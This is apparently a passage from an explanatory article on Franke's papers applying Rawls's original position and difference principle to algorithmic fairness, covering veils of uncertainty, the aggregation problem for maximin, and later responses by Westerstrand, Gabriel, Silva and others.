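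If the members know the probabilities, they can compare the two classifiers properly. Suppose that a member has 20,000 in savings and is moderately risk-averse, valuing wealth by its square root. For this member, having no insurance is as bad as a certain loss of about 983. Insurance with the strict classifier is as bad as a certain loss of 864, and insurance with the lenient one is as bad as a certain loss of 861, so the member narrowly prefers the lenient classifier. A risk-neutral member would have no preference, since the average loss is 850 in all three cases. The choice therefore depends on the members' attitude to risk as well as on the probabilities.

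Knowing the probabilities also does not guarantee that members will care about groups. If all five wrongful rejections fall on the minority of 200, a member who is equally likely to be anyone still has a 0.5 per cent chance of being wrongly rejected, the same as if the errors were spread evenly. Members who care only about their own expected utility will therefore be indifferent between the two patterns, even if they know everything about them. Members behind the veil of uncertainty can discuss error rates, but those who care only about expected utility would still ignore the kind of disparity that ProPublica found in COMPAS.

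Buchanan doubts that such a veil would produce a single answer. In *Rawls on Justice as Fairness*, a 1972 review of Rawls's book, he compares the choice of social rules to a choice of card games. In one game the winner gets 60 and the loser 40, and in another the split is 80 and 20. If both players have an equal chance of winning, Buchanan sees no reason to call one game fair and the other unfair. He considers the difference principle fair, but thinks many other rules may be fair too. By the same reasoning, both of the insurer's classifiers might be acceptable, as long as each member has an equal chance of suffering their errors.

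The review also raises a difficulty for Franke's proposal. Buchanan distinguishes constitutional choices, which set lasting rules, from operational choices made within those rules. People become uncertain about their own interests mainly when rules will last a long time, and Buchanan thought it "folly" to expect impartiality in short-run decisions. Franke wants to use the veil of uncertainty for detailed choices about software, which engineers may revise every few months. Engineers can still imagine that they do not know whose claim the software will judge, but their situation will not actually make them uncertain, as Buchanan and Tullock's veil requires. That veil fits better when the members of a mutual insurer adopt a policy on errors that will bind them for decades.

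### The four-stage sequence

Rawls's own theory gives the parties more information in three stages after they have chosen the principles of justice. As delegates to a constitutional convention, they learn general facts about their society, such as its resources and level of economic development, and design a just constitution. As legislators, they then make laws within it, knowing the full range of social and economic facts but not their own positions. Finally, as judges and administrators, they apply the rules to particular cases with no restrictions on what they know.

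Franke, crediting an anonymous reviewer, notes that something like a veil of uncertainty may therefore operate at the later stages. A legislature could learn how often claims software makes mistakes, and for which groups, and could limit those mistakes by law. Rawls applies the difference principle mainly at the legislative stage, but warns that applying it precisely usually takes more information than anyone has. The theory may not determine which of several policies is most just.

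Rawls also warned against equating this sequence with Buchanan and Tullock's theory, and Franke repeats the warning. In Rawls's sequence, delegates and legislators must apply principles of justice that the parties have already agreed on. Buchanan and Tullock ask which rules self-interested individuals would accept, without such principles to constrain them. The difference would matter to the minority of 200, because a legislator in Rawls's sequence has to consider the minority's prospects as a group, while a self-interested chooser need only consider the small chance of belonging to it.

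The sequence helps engineers less than it helps legislators. An engineer who adjusts one insurer's software resembles the administrators at the last stage, where Rawls sees no reason for a veil. A follower of Rawls might therefore use the original position to choose principles, the legislative stage to set standards on error rates, and no thought experiment for the individual product.

### Three positions

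Franke considers three positions tenable:

1. Use the original position only for AI governance, with a veil of ignorance.
2. Use it for governance with a veil of ignorance, and for detailed decisions about fairness with a veil of uncertainty.
3. Use it for both, with a veil of uncertainty throughout.

Franke does not choose among them, but insists that detailed decisions about error rates require knowledge of probabilities.

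Restricting the original position to governance stays closest to Rawls, but gives engineers no direct guidance on the choices they make most often. Using a different veil for each kind of decision requires a clear distinction between the kinds, and some decisions belong to both. For example, a national law that capped wrongful rejections would be high-level governance, but legislators would need probabilities to choose a sensible cap.

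Using the veil of uncertainty throughout avoids that problem but gives up some of the protection that ignorance provides. Rawls argued that the parties would not gamble with religious freedom even if they knew they would probably belong to the majority. Someone who may weigh probabilities can more easily accept a small chance of serious injustice in return for a likely gain. The veil of uncertainty also removes ignorance of probabilities, which Rawls later considered the least important of the three conditions for maximin.

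### How firm are our convictions about algorithms?

An anonymous reviewer pointed out to Franke that the original position's intuitive appeal is only a weak reason to think it useful for algorithms. An original position for algorithms also has to pass Rawls's test of reflective equilibrium, and Franke considers that test weaker here because our judgments about algorithmic fairness are so unsettled. Franke hopes that identifying the complications will help people eventually reach an equilibrium.

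The method can still work when some judgments are uncertain. Rawls said he had "much less assurance" about the correct distribution of wealth and authority, and he meant the principles to provide guidance there that convictions could not. Algorithmic fairness can also borrow some firm convictions from social justice, since racial discrimination is still wrong when software carries it out. But such convictions may be too general to decide between fairness measures. In the COMPAS dispute, people who agreed that racial discrimination was wrong could still disagree about which comparison of error rates would reveal it.

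The insurance example contains both kinds of case. Most people are confident that insurance is not unjust merely because insurers sometimes make mistakes, so when the difference principle appears to forbid it, they have good reason to revise the definition of the least advantaged. Far fewer have a firm view on whether sparing four members a wrongful rejection justifies making four more wrongful payments and raising the premium by 80. If the parties in an original position chose the lenient classifier, most people would have little to check that choice against.

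## How the paper has been cited and how the debate has continued

Salla Westerstrand, an information systems researcher at the University of Turku in Finland, uses Rawls's theory to write ethics guidelines for AI in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* (2024). Westerstrand briefly cites Franke on reflective equilibrium, for the view that adjusting Rawls's setup and principles to their context is particularly relevant to AI.

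Westerstrand's guidelines start directly from Rawls's two principles, without using the original position, and turn these principles into duties for organisations that build or use AI systems. Westerstrand therefore does not have to decide who belongs behind a veil of ignorance or how cautious they should be, but the guidelines depend on the answers Rawls gave for a whole society.

Westerstrand's *Towards just democracies in the age of pervasive digital systems* (2025) mentions Franke's paper only in a list of works on algorithmic fairness. Neither of Westerstrand's papers discusses the four complications. Other researchers have pursued similar questions at greater length, and Franke's 2024 sequel drew a published response.

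### Using the difference principle without the veil

Some researchers apply the difference principle to software without asking what anyone would choose from an original position. In *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs* (2023), Buijsman grants that Rawls did not mean his theory to govern every algorithmic decision, but still uses it to choose between measures of fairness. The difference principle concerns how well off people are in absolute terms, unlike measures that compare groups.

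Suppose a bank can satisfy either of two incompatible measures. Under the first, members of a marginalised group gain 300 on average and everyone else gains 500. Under the second, they gain 400 and everyone else gains 900. Narrowing the gap would mean choosing the first, but the difference principle favours the second. *Measuring the right thing* (2025) develops the approach based on the difference principle and recommends maximising the marginalised group's financial position. It also notes that Buijsman's only defence of choosing Rawls is an appeal to Rawls's influence.

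Franke's argument about attitudes to risk doesn't apply here, because nobody is choosing under uncertainty, but his argument about the least advantaged still does. The bank would have to show that the marginalised group is the worst off, and that a principle for a whole society is right for its software.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) avoids the second burden by calling the versions that apply to algorithms "maxmin" rather than Rawlsian. It describes the difference principle as maximin applied in a specific context and under specific conditions. Its reason for preferring such rules to strict equality is that making groups equal sometimes means making all of them worse off, which the groups themselves might refuse.

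### Does AI belong to the basic structure?

Franke's restriction of orthodox use to governance depends on distinguishing a society's main institutions from the products that people use within them. The philosopher Iason Gabriel makes that distinction less clear in *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022). As Westerstrand explains, Gabriel sees the basic structure as made up of sociotechnical systems, in which people and technology work together. He argues that Rawls's principles apply to AI because algorithms increasingly carry out the functions that secure fair background conditions, and because they affect people's lives profoundly. COMPAS illustrates the first reason, since a court that relies on its scores has made the software part of how it administers justice.

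Philosophers had already disagreed about whether private companies belong to the basic structure. Rawls's own remarks point both ways. He included the organisation of the economy, but he also criticised libertarians for treating the state like a private association, which suggests that he thought companies were a different kind of thing. Westerstrand describes three positions:

- On the coercive account, only institutions with the legal power to coerce people belong. Singer (2015) defends this by appealing to freedom of association, and holds that the state should regulate companies from outside.
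- On the profound effects account, an institution belongs if it greatly affects people's lives. Blanc and Al-Amoudi (2013) argue that companies now qualify, partly because welfare states have weakened.
- Berkey (2021) thinks membership is the wrong test. What matters is whether a company's actions affect people's ability to live as free and equal persons.

Westerstrand worries that Berkey's view stretches Rawls too far, since Rawls meant the principles only for the basic structure. But Westerstrand's own 2024 guidelines apply to every organisation that provides or deploys AI, whether public, private or non-profit. Taken literally, this includes a bakery that uses a chatbot to answer emails, even though the bakery lacks the profound impact that Westerstrand gives as a reason for including such organisations. Westerstrand's 2025 paper is more plausible because it concentrates on the providers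 of influential technologies, whose decisions escape democratic scrutiny and whom regulation alone, in Westerstrand's view, cannot control.

Even if those companies belong to the basic structure, most of Franke's restriction still applies, because it depends largely on how much is at stake in a decision, whether people can reverse it and whether they need to know error rates. A powerful company still makes thousands of small, reversible choices. Rawls counted the organisation of the economy as part of the basic structure, but he did not ask every buyer and seller to apply the difference principle.

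Gabriel's argument could still help with the decisions that Franke considers high-level. In Estonia, for example, public authorities have used digital systems to determine what employment support people receive. Adopting such a system is much like passing a law, and the original position might help a government decide what the system must guarantee. Setting the threshold at which the software refuses support would remain a detailed decision.

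Rawls's first principle is easier to extend to companies than the difference principle is, because a company can ask whether its product threatens freedom of thought without working out who is worst off in society. Westerstrand's first guideline requires developers and deployers to ensure that an AI system does not threaten anyone's basic liberties, so they should not enable mass surveillance, even to benefit the least advantaged. When Apple planned to scan iPhones for images of child abuse, the guideline would have required people to look first for other ways of protecting children.

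Westerstrand admits that political liberties are harder to protect in this way, because national constitutions define them while chatbots and social media operate across borders, including in undemocratic countries. This difficulty also affects Franke's proposal, which gives international conventions as an example of a suitable high-level decision. Rawls designed the two principles for a single society and gave a separate account of relations between peoples, so national laws are the safer example.

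Westerstrand's *Fairness in AI systems development* (2025) examines one such law, the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024. Westerstrand finds that the Act gives limited support to basic liberties, equality of opportunity and the least advantaged, and proposes a framework to help software companies go beyond compliance. The law may, for example, leave companies to choose which fairness measure to prefer when measures conflict. Franke's position suggests another remedy, improving the law. Companies can act sooner than legislatures, but a company that voluntarily gives up profit for the least advantaged may lose business to one that doesn't.

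### Can Rawls help with a single biased system?

Neomal Silva, an independent researcher, doubts that Rawls can help with individual cases at all. One case in *Justice and AI Fairness* (Silva, 2025) is an Amazon recruitment tool that rated CVs from one to five stars. Amazon had trained it on the CVs of people it had previously hired, mostly men, and the tool favoured men. Silva repeats Morten Bay's warning against taking Rawls's ideas out of context, but goes further and argues that Rawls's theory is unsuited to this kind of problem.

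The argument draws on Rawls's distinction between ideal theory, which describes a fully just society, and nonideal theory, which concerns how to get there by steps that are morally permissible, politically feasible and likely to succeed. Following the philosopher A. John Simmons, Silva argues that nonideal theory does not require people to remove every particular injustice. It could even permit them to leave one in place if removing it would delay progress towards a just society.

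Silva prefers the political theorist Iris Marion Young, who paid more attention to structural power, the way institutions and habits keep some groups below others. Silva illustrates this with a classroom exercise in which the American schoolteacher Jane Elliott told pupils that blue-eyed children were better than brown-eyed ones and gave the blue-eyed children more time to play. Silva adds an imaginary brown-eyed pupil, Suzy, whose raised hand the teacher gradually stops noticing. The teacher need not intend to ignore Suzy, just as Amazon need not have intended to reject women. Young's theory gives a role to groups in which people compare such experiences and learn to name them.

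Silva underrates Rawls's relevance to the Amazon case. A society in which recruitment software filters out women violates Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity. His theory therefore gives grounds for condemning the pattern, even though it includes no method Amazon could use to find or correct the fault.

Young's approach is better for finding the fault. Franke's veil of uncertainty lets engineers weigh error rates they already know, but it does not help them discover that they should have counted errors separately for men and women. Silva's argument therefore supports Franke's restriction of the orthodox original position, but counts against relying on adapted versions alone.

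Silva also criticises researchers who apply the difference principle to groups defined by race or gender, because Rawls defines the worst-off group as the people with the least income and wealth. This is another version of Franke's complication about the least advantaged. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls made an exception for societies that distribute basic rights by sex or race, where those groups also matter. But biased software usually causes inequality without a law assigning unequal rights, so the exception covers few of the cases that worry researchers.

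In a 2026 essay for the Prindle Institute, an American ethics centre, Schultz also begins from Rawls's focus on the basic structure, but considers whether algorithms might always be somewhat unfair because of how they work, rather than because of biased data. A focus on the basic structure cannot establish this by itself. If an algorithm lies outside the basic structure, Rawls's principles do not directly apply to it, so it neither satisfies nor violates them. Franke concludes more cautiously that people need a different or modified standard for decisions by such algorithms.

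### Why fair decisions may not add up

Franke (2024) argues in *Rawlsian Algorithmic Fairness and a Missing Aggregation Property of the Difference Principle* that even if engineers could apply the difference principle correctly to every system they build, society as a whole might still fail to satisfy it.

An invented example with two people and two decisions shows why. The first decision offers either 3 to each person, or 2 to the first person and 9 to the second. The second decision offers either 3 to each person, or 9 to the first person and 2 to the second. Maximin selects the equal split both times, because the worst-off person then gets 3 instead of 2.

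| First decision | Second decision | Totals | Worst-off person's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | (3, 3) | (6, 6) | 6 |
| (2, 9) | (3, 3) | (5, 12) | 5 |
| (3, 3) | (9, 2) | (12, 5) | 5 |
| (2, 9) | (9, 2) | (11, 11) | 11 |

The two options that maximin rejects would together have given both people 11 instead of 6. But if only one decision-maker chooses the unequal split, the worst-off person's total falls from 6 to 5. The decision-makers would have to coordinate, and engineers at different companies usually have no way to do so. Franke's 2021 paper restricted the orthodox version to governance mainly because of the kinds of choices that engineers face. The example adds another reason for this restriction, which is that someone has to consider the decisions together.

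The general relationship is

$$\min_i \sum_k x_i^k \;\ge\; \sum_k \min_i x_i^k,$$

where $x_i^k$ is what person $i$ receives from decision $k$. The left side is the worst-off person's total, which the difference principle is supposed to raise. The right side adds up the lowest amount from each decision, and this is all that separate uses of maximin can raise. For the two unequal splits, the left side is 11 and the right side is only 4.

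The two sides are equal when the same person is worst off every time. If the second decision had also offered (2, 9), the unequal splits would have added up to (4, 18), and applying maximin to each decision would have correctly given (6, 6). The example therefore depends on different people losing in different decisions. Much research on algorithmic fairness concerns cases where the same groups do badly in lending, hiring and the courts. Separate uses of maximin may work better there than the example suggests.

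Engineers who apply maximin to the software alone can still go wrong if the person who does worst in a decision is not the person who is worst off in life. Suppose one person already has 10 and another has 50. The software can give them 3 each, or give 5 to the poorer and 2 to the richer. Maximin applied to the software alone chooses 3 each, which leaves the poorer person with 13 instead of 15. To avoid this, the engineers would need to know what everyone already has.

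Adapted versions of the original position can have the same problem. With $\alpha = 0.5$, Heidari and colleagues' measure is the average of the square roots of people's benefits, so (3, 3) scores about 1.73 and (1, 5.5) about 1.67. If a second decision offered (3, 3) or (5.5, 1), the equal split would again score higher. Choosing it both times would give each person a total of 6, while choosing the unequal splits would give each 6.5. A rule that maximised average benefit would avoid the problem, since the highest average in each decision also produces the highest average overall. But that rule ignores how benefits are distributed, and concern about distribution is why people turned to Rawls.

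Similar problems affect other theories of fairness. Paseau and Saunders (2015), in *Fairness and Aggregation*, point out that two unfair distributions can add up to a fair total, as (2, 9) and (9, 2) do, and two fair ones to an unfair total. Wintein and Heilmann (2018), in *Theories of Fairness and Aggregation*, credit them with proving that no non-trivial theory of fairness can guarantee that fair parts make a fair whole. They reply that some theories avoid the problem, particularly ones based on cooperative game theory, which studies how people should divide what they gain by working together. So the difference principle's lack of this guarantee is a weak reason to prefer just any rival, though it is a good reason not to apply the principle piecemeal.

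Rawls had a related reason for starting with the basic structure. He wrote that unless society regulates this structure, "an initially just social process will eventually cease to be just", however fair each transaction looks by itself. Franke's argument applies the same concern to software, where it holds even if every engineer follows the difference principle perfectly.

### What would help instead?

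In December 2024, *Philosophy & Technology* published a response, *If the Difference Principle Won't Make a Real Difference in Algorithmic Fairness, What Will?* The response agrees that applying the difference principle locally does not secure fairness across society, and suggests that taxing billionaires or introducing a universal basic income might do more to reduce inequality. It also criticises the limits of Rawlsian political philosophy and calls for collective action.

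Taxes have an advantage over better software because they can correct the total, whatever combination of decisions produced it. If two decisions leave two people with totals of 4 and 18, a transfer of 7 gives each of them 11 without the engineers having to coordinate. But Rawls intended the difference principle for institutions such as the tax system, so taxation is hardly an alternative to his theory. Money also cannot make up for every unfair decision. A basic income does not compensate a defendant whom a court wrongly detains, and Rawls put liberty before income. Courts and employers would therefore still need fair software even in a society with much less economic inequality.

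An online forum post discusses whether Franke's argument also applies to a single, very powerful system. Its example is a national system that sets everyone's income tax, pays their benefits and adjusts their health insurance premiums every month. A defender of Rawls could say that this system is part of the basic structure, and that a legislature may instruct it to maximise the position of the worst-off. The post argues in reply that the basic structure consists of many institutions, which Rawls wanted people to assess as one scheme. The system would still interact with housing, labour markets and other software, so the same problem would arise at a higher level.

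Whether that reply succeeds depends on what the legislature tells the system to maximise. If the system maximises the smallest benefit payment, it ignores people's wages and repeats the mistake of the separate decisions. If it maximises the lowest total income, it can offset much of what other institutions do to people's finances. But the system still could not give someone a job that recruitment software had unfairly refused them, and Rawls ranked fair opportunity above the difference principle.
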